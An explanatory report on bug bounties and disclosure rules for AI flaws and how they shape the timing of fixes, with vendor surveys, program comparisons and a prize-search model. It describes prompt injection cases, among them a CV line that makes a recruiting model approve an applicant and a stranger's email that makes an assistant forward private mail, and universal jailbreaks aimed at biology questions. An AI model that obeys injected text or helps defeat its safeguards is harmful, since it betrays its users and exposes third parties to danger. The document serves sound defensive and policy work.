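# Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure rules for AI systems, and how they affect the timing of fixes and attacks

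## The stages between finding a flaw in an AI system and fixing it

Security researchers, academics, ordinary customers, and sometimes criminals find defects in AI systems before the companies that released them do. To encourage well-meaning finders to come forward, many companies publish rules on what people may test and report, and some pay for the reports. Makers of ordinary software did this long before AI companies did. The rules influence how soon a finder tells the company, how long the company takes to respond, when everyone else learns of the defect, and how long attackers can use it.

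### Terms

A flaw is any reportable defect in an AI system. The term is broader than "vulnerability" in ordinary software. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* gives the usual definition of a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the guide is from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and software makers.) *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in nearly the same words but adds violations of policies on safety and on other undesirable effects.

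A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone gain access, data or control they should not have, such as a bug in a chatbot's website that shows one customer another customer's conversations. A safety flaw lets a system produce harmful output or take harmful actions even when nobody has breached its security, as when a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. For example, a user might word a request so that the model explains how to make a poison it would normally refuse to discuss. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. In a prompt injection, the harmful text comes from a third party and is part of the data the AI system reads, but the system obeys it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under that name, gives an example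 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and the model approves one applicant because he hid a line in his CV telling it to. Prompt injection is both a security and a safety problem. It gives an outsider control of the system, as a security flaw would, but OpenAI takes reports of it through its safety program and may reroute them to the security team.

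A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. One version of OpenAI's security bounty rules listed rewards of $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability and a maximum of $20,000. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells people how to report a flaw and what the company promises in return. A web page that gives an email address and promises an answer within a week would qualify, even if it offers no money. Many policies include a safe harbor, the company's promise not to sue people or close their accounts over good-faith research.

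Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the developer about the flaw privately, and both wait to publish until a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. If a student reports a data leak in March and presents it at a conference in June, the embargo is the period in between, when both sides keep the flaw secret. OpenAI asks finders to keep a flaw secret until its security team authorizes release, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

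### The order of events

For ordinary software, CERT/CC divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the remedy. Questions about timing need a slightly different list, which should start when the developer introduces the flaw and include its exploitation by attackers. It should also split remediation into mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to use or less damaging, and a full fix, which removes the cause, because mitigation often arrives well before the full fix. That gives eight events: introduction, discovery, report, triage, mitigation, full fix, publication and exploitation. Triage is the developer's check of whether a report is valid, new and serious. Exploitation can begin on any day after introduction.

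In an invented case, a company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email and can send replies. On 2 March it adds a feature with a prompt injection flaw that lets a stranger's message make the assistant forward private mail. A researcher discovers the flaw on 6 April and reports it on 9 April. The company confirms the report on 20 April, and on 24 April it makes the assistant ask the customer before sending anything. On 15 June it finishes a redesign that stops a stranger's text from triggering sending at all, and on 29 June the company and the researcher both publish details of the flaw.

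| Interval | Length in the example | Rules that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to discovery | 35 days | Size of rewards, permission to test |
| Discovery to report | 3 days | Rewards for the first finder only, safe harbor, a reporting address people can find |
| Report to end of triage | 11 days | Limits on who may submit, required evidence |
| Report to mitigation | 15 days | Publication deadlines, company targets for response |
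| Report to full fix | 67 days | Publication deadlines, company targets for response |
| Report to publication (the embargo) | 81 days | Confidentiality terms, publication deadlines |

Time-to-fix runs from the report to a working remedy, so this company could truthfully claim either 15 days or 67, depending on which remedy it counts. A time-to-fix figure means little unless readers know which remedy it refers to.

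If criminals start to use the flaw on 20 March, customers lose mail for 35 days until the mitigation. This is zero-day exploitation, meaning use before public disclosure. For the first 20 of those days the company has no report to act on, so only earlier discovery or a quicker report could have helped. Criminals might instead find the flaw on their own on 10 April. Researchers call this rediscovery, and CERT/CC warns reporters to expect it, because if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can too. Customers would then be exposed for 14 days, and triage accounts for 10 of them.

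If the researcher hears nothing for eight days and publishes on 17 April, people who could never have found the flaw themselves can exploit it for a week. But customers also learn of it, and the careful ones switch the feature off. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers can protect themselves and whether attackers already knew about the flaw. CERT/CC warns generally that publishing a flaw without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until there is one. If attacks begin only on 30 June, the day after the planned publication, customers of the company's own service are safe, and the victims are businesses that run their own copy of the assistant and have not updated it. The risk is smaller in the weeks between the mitigation and the full fix, and it falls mostly on people who click "yes" without reading.

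### How flaws in AI systems differ from software bugs

An ordinary software bug usually behaves the same way every time, which makes a report easy to check. A language model's outputs vary from run to run, so an attack that worked for the finder may fail for the person doing triage. OpenAI (2026) deals with this by requiring that a reported prompt injection work at least 50% of the time. An injection that works exactly half the time will still fail three attempts in a row one time in eight. One that works one time in ten falls short of OpenAI's threshold, but an attacker who sent it to a thousand people's assistants would hijack about a hundred of them. The variation also makes fixes slower to test. If attempts are independent, a tester needs roughly 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time.

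A second difference is that some flaws in AI systems may never be fully fixable. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, observed that a machine-learning model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so its vulnerabilities are often harder to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in line between instruction and data, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Developers can still limit the damage, for instance by denying a model access to privileged tools while it reads email from strangers.

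Companies and researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed directly. OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its security bounty because, it says, they are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and Google has said that such issues need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Neither side is neutral. The companies are defending their own policies, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave work at AI safety organizations and are arguing for better reporting channels, and one of them has had a serious report go unanswered. Part of the disagreement is probably about what "fix" means. A filter that blocks one family of jailbreaks is a mitigation that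 can be quick to add, whereas making a model that no rewording can defeat is a research problem. Even a company that can only add filters gains a good deal from an early report.

The same flaw can also affect several companies' systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI failures may transfer between models and systems, and Longpre and colleagues describe "universal flaws" that affect many developers' systems at once (a universal jailbreak, by contrast, works across many requests). When many ordinary software products share a faulty component, its maintainer can often write one patch for all of them. A jailbreak that works on four companies' models may need four separate fixes, ready on four different dates. When the first company finishes and publishes, the other three may not have started. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and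 found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same problem.

The time a fix takes also depends on how the developer distributes the model. When people use a model on the company's own servers, the company can change it for everyone at once, which nearly eliminates the deployment phase that ordinary software makers wait on. The company or a government can also turn the model off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. If a developer instead releases the model's weights, the files of numbers that make it up, it can publish a better version later but cannot recall or alter the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone can also retrain a copy for new purposes. *Policy Pulse* (2026),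 a newsletter on disclosure policy, discussed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with released weights, and told companies to plan for these "uncontrolled fine-tunes" when they write guidance for people who report flaws. An embargo is less useful for such models because there is no date after which every copy is safe.

### The first bounties for AI systems

The idea of paying people to find flaws in AI systems appeared in 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) asked whether vendors should offer bounties for AI-specific exploits, whether governments or charities might pay where vendors would not, and what the equivalent of "patching" would be. It also asked whether people should assume AI systems are vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private warnings unnecessary. Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020),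 by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems. It called the analogy with software bugs imperfect and suggested that a company might sometimes pay for a finding it had no way to fix, since users benefit from accurate documentation. Twitter ran the first such bounty, with $7,000 in prizes, from 30 July to 6 August 2021. It covered the algorithm Twitter used to crop images and was separate from the company's security bounty (Twitter, 2021). Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reported that the winner had shown a preference for slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned faces, that several entrants had found similar harms, and that the biases seemed to be in the core model, often learned from its training data. There was no line of code to correct, and Twitter's main remedy, begun before the contest,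 was to stop cropping most photos this way. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, criticized the program for giving nothing to the users who had raised the alarm in 2020. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), which searched material published up to 2024, found only four later programs, all time-limited contests, and no second public one from Twitter.

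In April 2023, OpenAI launched a bounty that paid set amounts per vulnerability (Pringle, 2023, *Fortune*). According to TechTarget's launch coverage, the program excluded model safety issues, and people who found a jailbreak could report it through a separate form for no reward. This reversed the 2020 suggestion, since the lack of a direct fix was now a reason not to pay. Programs for safety flaws came later. Anthropic announced an expansion of its own program in August 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre and the UK's AI Security Institute thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help, much as vulnerability disclosure helps to secure ordinary software. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety flaws that do not count as security vulnerabilities.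 It still excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI accepts only in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Anthropic has since opened an unpaid channel through which anyone may report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

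## Which AI flaws can be reported, and what protects the reporter

Companies often learn about flaws from outsiders. Whether an outsider reports a flaw depends partly on the program's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. Suppose a student discovers that a chatbot will write convincing fake insurance claims if the request is worded in a certain way. If the company accepts jailbreak reports, she might report the trick that evening, and the company may have time to work on a filter before someone else finds it. If jailbreaks are out of scope, she might post the trick online, where fraudsters could learn of it as soon as the company does. Or she might do nothing, leaving the company unaware of the flaw until someone else, possibly a fraudster, finds it, perhaps months later.

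"Out of scope" often means only that the company won't pay for a report, and some companies still accept reports of excluded flaws by email or web form. An unpaid channel gives the company the same head start as a paid one, provided that finders use it and someone reads their reports. If a company has no channel, the finder has to guess at an address, and the company's time-to-fix doesn't include the days this takes.

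### A survey of 264 AI vendors

The broadest evidence on which reports AI companies accept comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025). The team searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner in nine product categories. They left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website. They found 168 documents by searching the big bounty platforms, the web, and a database of security.txt files, in which websites can post a contact for security reports. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI-related flaws, and the team sorted the relevant passages by theme. Two members independently labeled 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team also checked archived copies of the policies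 to see when the wording on AI had changed.

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even a security email address. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a policy without rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address. The team may have missed a few channels, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, so the share of AI users whose vendor has no channel is probably well below 36%.

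Reports can also reach the right company late because many AI products run on a model that another company built. Someone who finds a flaw in a travel assistant may not know whose model it uses, or whether the fault lies in the model or in the app around it. If they report it to the travel company, the model's developer learns of it only when the travel company passes it on. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward such reports or disclose which AI services they depend on, so that finders can contact the right company directly.

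Only 48 of the 264 AI companies sampled (18%) mentioned AI, and the rest gave finders no explicit guidance about it. Of the 14 policies that named prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it (71%). Nine of the ten that named model extraction, which means copying a model or its secrets by querying it, accepted it. For jailbreaks, 3 of 11 did (27%), and for hallucination, when a model states falsehoods as fact, 1 of 7 did (14%, though the paper's introduction gives 17%). These acceptance rates cover only the policies that named each flaw. Across the whole sample, just ten companies (under 4%) had told finders in writing that they accepted reports of prompt injection, and three had done so for jailbreaks.

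A vendor may still fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. The policy of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention them, yet Cursor had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Vendors also agreed much more when they described a flaw by its result. All nine policies that listed unauthorized access to data accepted it, whether or not the attacker got in through an AI model. A finder who can show that an injection exposes another customer's files therefore has a good chance with almost any program, including those whose policies don't mention AI flaws. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice has far fewer places to report it. Only about 5% of vendors accepted reports on discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, while these made up 41% of the 320 publicly reported incidents that the team linked to vendors in the sample.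 The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on press coverage, which probably inflates that share, since a chatbot's offensive remark makes news more easily than a data leak that a company quietly fixes.

The paper sorts the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors say how to report AI flaws, and they vary a good deal in how much help they give. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively ask for such reports and describe what counts, often with testing guides or separate severity ratings. Twenty-nine, such as Apple and Amazon, mostly add AI products or flaw types to their existing lists without much explanation. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, offered no reward for AI issues but pointed finders to an unpaid form or address. The 115 "silent" vendors have some way to report flaws but have not updated their policies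 for AI. The 103 "restrictive" ones are the 96 without any channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. (The proactive vendors and those seven add up to 53 that mention AI, not 48, so the 18% may be slightly too low.)

Vendors that mentioned AI were also more likely to make some commitment on response or resolution times, doing so in 65% of their policies, compared with 31% of traditional ones. But the promises ranged from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible", and a company can keep a promise to respond without fixing anything. The study looked only at written policies and did not measure how long finders waited.

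Vendors' policies tended to cover AI flaws only years after researchers had described them. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to say they accepted reports of such attacks in 2023. The earliest policy in the sample to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, in December 2018, and it excluded AI reports, although reports of harm from AI systems go back to 2012. The delay was shorter for language models. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, seven of the vendors updated their policies for AI in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Piao and colleagues date the first acceptance of prompt injection reports to 2020, by the software company Asana, but that date looks doubtful because they give both March and June of that year, and the phrase came into common use only in 2022. They also caution that a vendor may have been accepting AI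 flaws under its general rules long before those rules mentioned AI. The lag in wording is therefore an upper limit on how long finders had no vendor to report to, but they may have been unsure for longer about whether their reports would be accepted.

### What four programs accept

The survey ended in August 2025, and the largest developers have changed their rules since. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty that covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent, and cases where an agent does something harmful on its own or misuses OpenAI's website at scale. It also covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about how the model reasons, and ways around account bans and similar controls. Reporting a flaw outside these categories may still earn a reward if the flaw leads directly to user harm and OpenAI could fix it with "actionable, discrete remediation steps".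 OpenAI decides these cases individually.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reported a similar condition for the whole program: a problem must lie in the design or implementation of a live product and be addressable through a clear set of steps. OpenAI told finders that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This helps the engineers, because each reported problem has a plausible remedy, but it gives finders more work to do before they report. Someone who has found a real danger but can't see how OpenAI would fix it may spend a week looking for a remedy, or decide not to report it. The rule that an injection must work at least half the time adds less delay, since a finder can usually check that in an afternoon.

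Google gave AI its own reward program in October 2025. Its categories mostly describe what the attacker achieves, such as changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information, stealing a model's parameters or permanently shutting down a service. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed prompt injections among the flaws Google would pay for. Both can be roughly right if Google pays based on the result, regardless of the method. An injection that deletes a stranger's calendar would then count as an attack on the stranger's data, while one that only makes Gemini say something odd would not. Google asks people to report the second kind through the feedback buttons in its products and to include the model and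 the context. These reports are unpaid, so the finder has less reason to hurry, but Google still learns of the problem.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and pays specifically for universal jailbreaks. Participants try to get past Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic gives each accepted participant a list of harmful questions about biology and pays up to $35,000, depending on how many detailed and accurate answers the jailbreak extracts. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced an earlier, invitation-only round in 2024. That round paid up to $15,000, but it also covered chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and it tested filters that the company had not yet released. Testing before release is the best case for timing,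 since the company can fix a flaw before any customer or attacker can reach it.

The narrow scope gives people who want the reward a reason to delay reporting. Someone outside the program who happens to find a universal jailbreak has to apply, wait for a decision and sign a confidentiality agreement before claiming the reward. The 2024 announcement also invited anyone to report safety problems by email, so someone who doesn't care about the money could report the same day. OpenAI's private biology program works in much the same way, with an application, a confidentiality agreement and, since July 2026, a $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak, up from $25,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

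0DIN, a bounty program connected with Mozilla, pays for reports of flaws in other companies' models. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed about 40 models and products, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. 0DIN paid $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails, with some subjects excluded, and up to $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. People can therefore be paid for jailbreaks that OpenAI and Google exclude, which perhaps gives them a reason not to post them. But only the model's developer can fix the flaw, and it can't start until 0DIN passes the report on. The scope page does not cover when or whether that happens.

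| Program | What it pays for | Maximum pay | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; no general jailbreaks | No figure in the launch announcement | Public program, through the Bugcrowd platform |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that alter or leak a victim's data, steal model parameters or disable a service; no jailbreaks | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Outside researchers |
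| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks and other flaws in many companies' models | $15,000; $1,000 for a guardrail jailbreak | No rule on the scope page |

Most of these companies also run a separate program for ordinary security vulnerabilities, with different rewards. For example, the higher rewards in Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) are for OpenAI's security bounty, not its safety bounty. A finder who is unsure which program covers a flaw can lose some time.

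### Should bounties cover jailbreaks?

When vendors in the survey explained why they excluded an AI flaw of any kind, eight said that it had too little demonstrable impact and seven that the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned trouble reproducing the flaw, and four accepted a low risk. Only two said that they could not patch it, although the lack of a discrete fix is the reason companies have given most prominently.

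Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, gives the fullest defense of excluding jailbreaks from bounties. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so it is hard to identify a victim. Google rewards whoever reports a flaw first, and it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so blocking them all could be impossible. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make the related point that a risk of abuse often comes with a useful feature the company wants to keep, so the sensible response is to limit misuse at scale. For example, a model that can explain how diseases spread is useful to nurses, and Google would not want to remove that ability just because somebody might misuse it.

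Companies also fear getting too many trivial reports. Anyone with a free account can get a chatbot to swear, and OpenAI lists rude language and easily searchable information as examples of what it does not want reported. Each report takes a person's time, and when Google's staff can't reproduce one, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the finder did, or they just need to keep trying. A hundred worthless reports ahead of a serious one could delay it by weeks.

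There isn't much data on how many reports companies would receive if they accepted jailbreaks. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the program's first year, and about one in six led a product team to take some mitigating step, close to the rate for its other programs. But jailbreaks were already out of scope, so those figures don't show how many jailbreak reports would have come in. In October 2026 Google stopped taking most reports to its open-source software program because of automated and mostly invalid submissions, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. That program concerns ordinary software, but the decision suggests that a large company can run out of people to read reports.

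Some of these arguments are weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which is reassuring if the worry is that a stranger will read your email. It matters much less if the user is trying to make a pathogen, which would harm people who never used the chatbot. The argument about infinite jailbreaks is better, but a filter that blocks only some of them is still worth having. Anthropic and OpenAI have also shown that a program can define its target narrowly enough to judge entries, using a fixed set of questions and a test for whether the answers are good. Their biology programs exclude nearly all the reports that would otherwise flood in, so the volume problem seems to be a reason to narrow the scope rather than refuse all jailbreaks.

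Google has moved a little in this direction. It said researchers had consistently asked it to include jailbreaks, and it would give selected researchers grants to study them. These grants can lead to useful findings, but they don't help a student who finds a jailbreak by accident.

Critics of exclusion reply that if a company won't accept a jailbreak report, the finder will publish the jailbreak, and attackers will get it as early as the company does. This seems likely in at least some cases, because a finder who can't earn money can still build a reputation quickly by posting screenshots. Anthropic appears to have a similar concern, since one stated aim of its program is to encourage people to use one legitimate channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks. But this is only the company's hope for its own program, and it concerns jailbreaks that are already public, so it isn't evidence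 that exclusion made anyone publish or that including jailbreaks would have kept them private.

A proper test would compare the date each jailbreak first appeared online with the date the company first received a report of it, before and after the company changed its scope. Piao and colleagues call for studies of how policy design affects reporting and fixes, which their own data can't show. Even if critics are right about publication, a company wouldn't have to pay for every report. An open, unpaid form read by a real person would let most finders report privately, and the company could keep its money for the few jailbreaks that take weeks of skilled work to find. People who want money or credit may still prefer to post publicly, so the form would recover only part of the lost time.

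### Legal risk, account bans and safe harbor

A finder may also keep quiet for fear of legal action. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offense to access a computer without authorization, and companies can also sue under it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. It is often unclear how either law applies to someone who types words into a chatbot she is allowed to use, and that uncertainty can be enough to deter a student without a lawyer. She may also have agreed to terms of service that forbid trying to get around safeguards, which would make her test a breach of contract even if it broke no law.

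For most people, the more likely penalty is probably losing their account. To the company, a researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack looks much like a criminal who wants that help, and an automated system may ban both. A ban during the project delays the report, and a later ban prevents the researcher from checking whether the fix works. Either may also lock her out of other work she does with the same account. Researchers who know this may test less, or test a competitor's model that has looser rules.

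Policies often do little to settle these worries. In the survey, 36% of the traditional policies had a section on legal compliance, and three quarters of those sections required finders to obey all applicable laws without naming any. Safe harbor clauses appeared in 18% of traditional policies and 67% of policies that mentioned AI. The 67% figure is encouraging, but it describes only 48 vendors. A general safe harbor written for security research also might not cover someone who makes a model produce instructions for a weapon.

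*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that the major AI developers promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research and to protect such research from account suspensions. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A traditional safe harbor is most likely to lack the second promise, which AI researchers need because the company controls their only means of testing a hosted model. The paper also argued that companies' own access programs are no substitute, because they let the company choose who examines it.

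Some bounties give the people they admit part of this protection. Anthropic gives participants free access to a special version of its model for authorized testing, so they should not risk a ban if they follow the rules. Google's prohibited use policy has exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and Google has said that these let academics and journalists report flaws through its feedback buttons. Neither arrangement helps someone who learns only after testing that she needed permission.

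HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's program, published a standard set of promises called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. HackerOne had offered a similar standard for ordinary security research since 2022, and companies can adopt both. A shared text saves researchers the time of interpreting a new policy for every company. The exemption from terms of service partly meets the 2024 proposal, but because it is limited, a company could still ban a researcher's account.

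The framework binds only companies that adopt it. HackerOne offers it to its own customers, whereas OpenAI runs both of its bounties on Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The promises also cover only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the maker of the travel assistant adopts the framework but rents its model from another developer, it can authorize tests of its own app, but it can't promise that the developer won't object to the prompts that reach its servers. If the developer did object, the assistant's maker could only help the researcher respond. A company's promise also doesn't bind a public prosecutor, although written authorization should make a charge of unauthorized access much harder to bring.

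HackerOne argues that legal ambiguity slows research and that its framework will help companies find problems earlier. It sells services to those companies, and its announcement included no figures on how long researchers hesitate or how many give up. The framework probably makes the most difference to independent researchers, who would otherwise pay for legal advice themselves, and the least to people who never read the terms.

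## Rewards that go only to the first finder

A finder with permission to test a system still has to decide whether the search is worth her time. Many bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, so she might work on one for three weeks and earn nothing because someone else reported it the day before. This rule makes sense for companies because one report is usually enough to start work on a fix, and paying for every report might encourage finders to have their friends submit the same flaw.

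Some AI bounties pay only the first person to reach a goal, such as finding a universal jailbreak that works on a set list of questions. A second person who reaches the goal by a completely different method may get nothing, even though the company has learned about another weakness in its safeguards.

### First-finder prizes at OpenAI and Anthropic

The first of OpenAI's private biology bounties covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI might also pay smaller amounts for partial wins, at its discretion. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes for a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty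 Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and dropped the $10,000 prize, so a team that needed two prompts could receive only a discretionary award.

| Model | Testing period | Questions | Fixed prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 and $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 and $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 from 9 July |
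| GPT-5.6 | Ongoing from July 2026 | Not announced | $50,000 |

When OpenAI made the program permanent in July 2026, it described the $50,000 as the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and dropped the word "first". A second finder might now earn the full amount, but the wording is ambiguous. OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of these rounds, and participants sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has won or whether OpenAI doubled the prize because nobody had.

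Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early trial in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of the company's filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a lighter version and let the public attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. This challenge had eight questions, one per level, and at first no prize. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

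For five days, nobody passed all eight levels. The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, reported that an Anthropic employee announced the first full pass on 9 February and said no one had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the time the challenge closed the next day, four participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that was borderline universal. (HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* calls them four teams, and at least one winner was a pair.) Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, including $25,000 to the two who had won neither prize and would have received nothing under the announced terms.

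Almost 14,000 people tried the challenge, but Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 who passed at least one level. This group spent about 3,700 hours on it, so the $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, and the $30,000 that Anthropic had promised comes to about $8. Many of them probably took part because they were curious, wanted the reputation, or overestimated their chances.

### How a prize attracts searchers

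*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models mathematically how many people will search for a prize and how likely they are to succeed. The model applies to anything a crowd might look for, such as software bugs. The results are proofs about idealized searchers and don't use data from real bounties.

In the model, a sponsor invites *n* people to look for one flaw and offers a prize *V*. Each person knows her own search cost, including the other work she would give up, but not anyone else's. She either searches or stays out. Each searcher finds the flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others. If several people find it, the sponsor gives the whole prize to one of them at random.

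Everyone whose cost is below some threshold *t* will search. A person exactly at the threshold, the marginal searcher, expects to break even, so her cost equals *V* times her chance of winning. All searchers are equally likely to win, which means that her chance is the probability that anybody finds the flaw divided by the expected number of searchers. If *F(t)* is the probability that a person's cost is below *t*, the condition is

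t = V × [1 − (1 − qF(t))ⁿ] ÷ [nF(t)]

The term 1 − *qF(t)* is the chance that one invited person doesn't find the flaw, either because she stays out or because she searches and fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* invited people miss it.

Suppose a company invites two people to look for a flaw and offers $10,000 to whoever finds it first. Each person's search cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, and anyone who searches is sure to find the flaw. The threshold is then about $6,667. Someone with that cost has a one-in-three chance of being the only searcher, in which case she wins. Otherwise both search and she wins half the time. Her overall chance of winning is two in three, so her expected reward is about $6,667, equal to her cost. The flaw stays hidden only if neither person searches, which happens one time in nine, so the chance of discovery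 is about 89%.

It would be natural to expect a big enough crowd to find anything. But each new searcher lowers everyone else's chance of winning, and people stop joining once the expected reward falls to the lowest cost that anyone has. In an unlimited crowd, if *m* is the expected number of searchers, the chance that all of them fail is e^(−qm). People stop joining when

lowest cost = V × (1 − e^(−qm)) ÷ m

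The chance of discovery depends only on how the lowest cost compares with *qV*, the amount a lone searcher could expect to win. The table assumes a $25,000 prize and a 10% chance of success for each searcher, so *qV* is $2,500.

| Lowest search cost | As a share of qV | Expected searchers | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2 | 49.7 | 99.3% |
| $1,250 | 0.5 | 15.9 | 79.7% |
| $2,000 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 37.1% |

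The middle row matches an example in the paper where the prize is 1, the chance of success is 50% and the lowest cost is 0.25. The lowest cost is again half of *qV*, and Gersbach and colleagues also get a limit of 79.7%. In their example, the chance of discovery is 48% with ten invited people, 74% with a hundred and 79% with two thousand, so inviting more people brings the chance closer to the limit but can't raise it above that.

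Much of the effort in these crowds is duplicate work. In the middle row, about 16 people each spend $1,250 worth of time, roughly $20,000 in total, and still miss the flaw one time in five. The sponsor expects to pay out the same amount, so the searchers as a group only break even. A larger prize helps most when searching is expensive relative to the reward. Doubling the prize to $50,000 would raise the chance of discovery from 37% to 89% in the bottom row but would barely change it in the top row.

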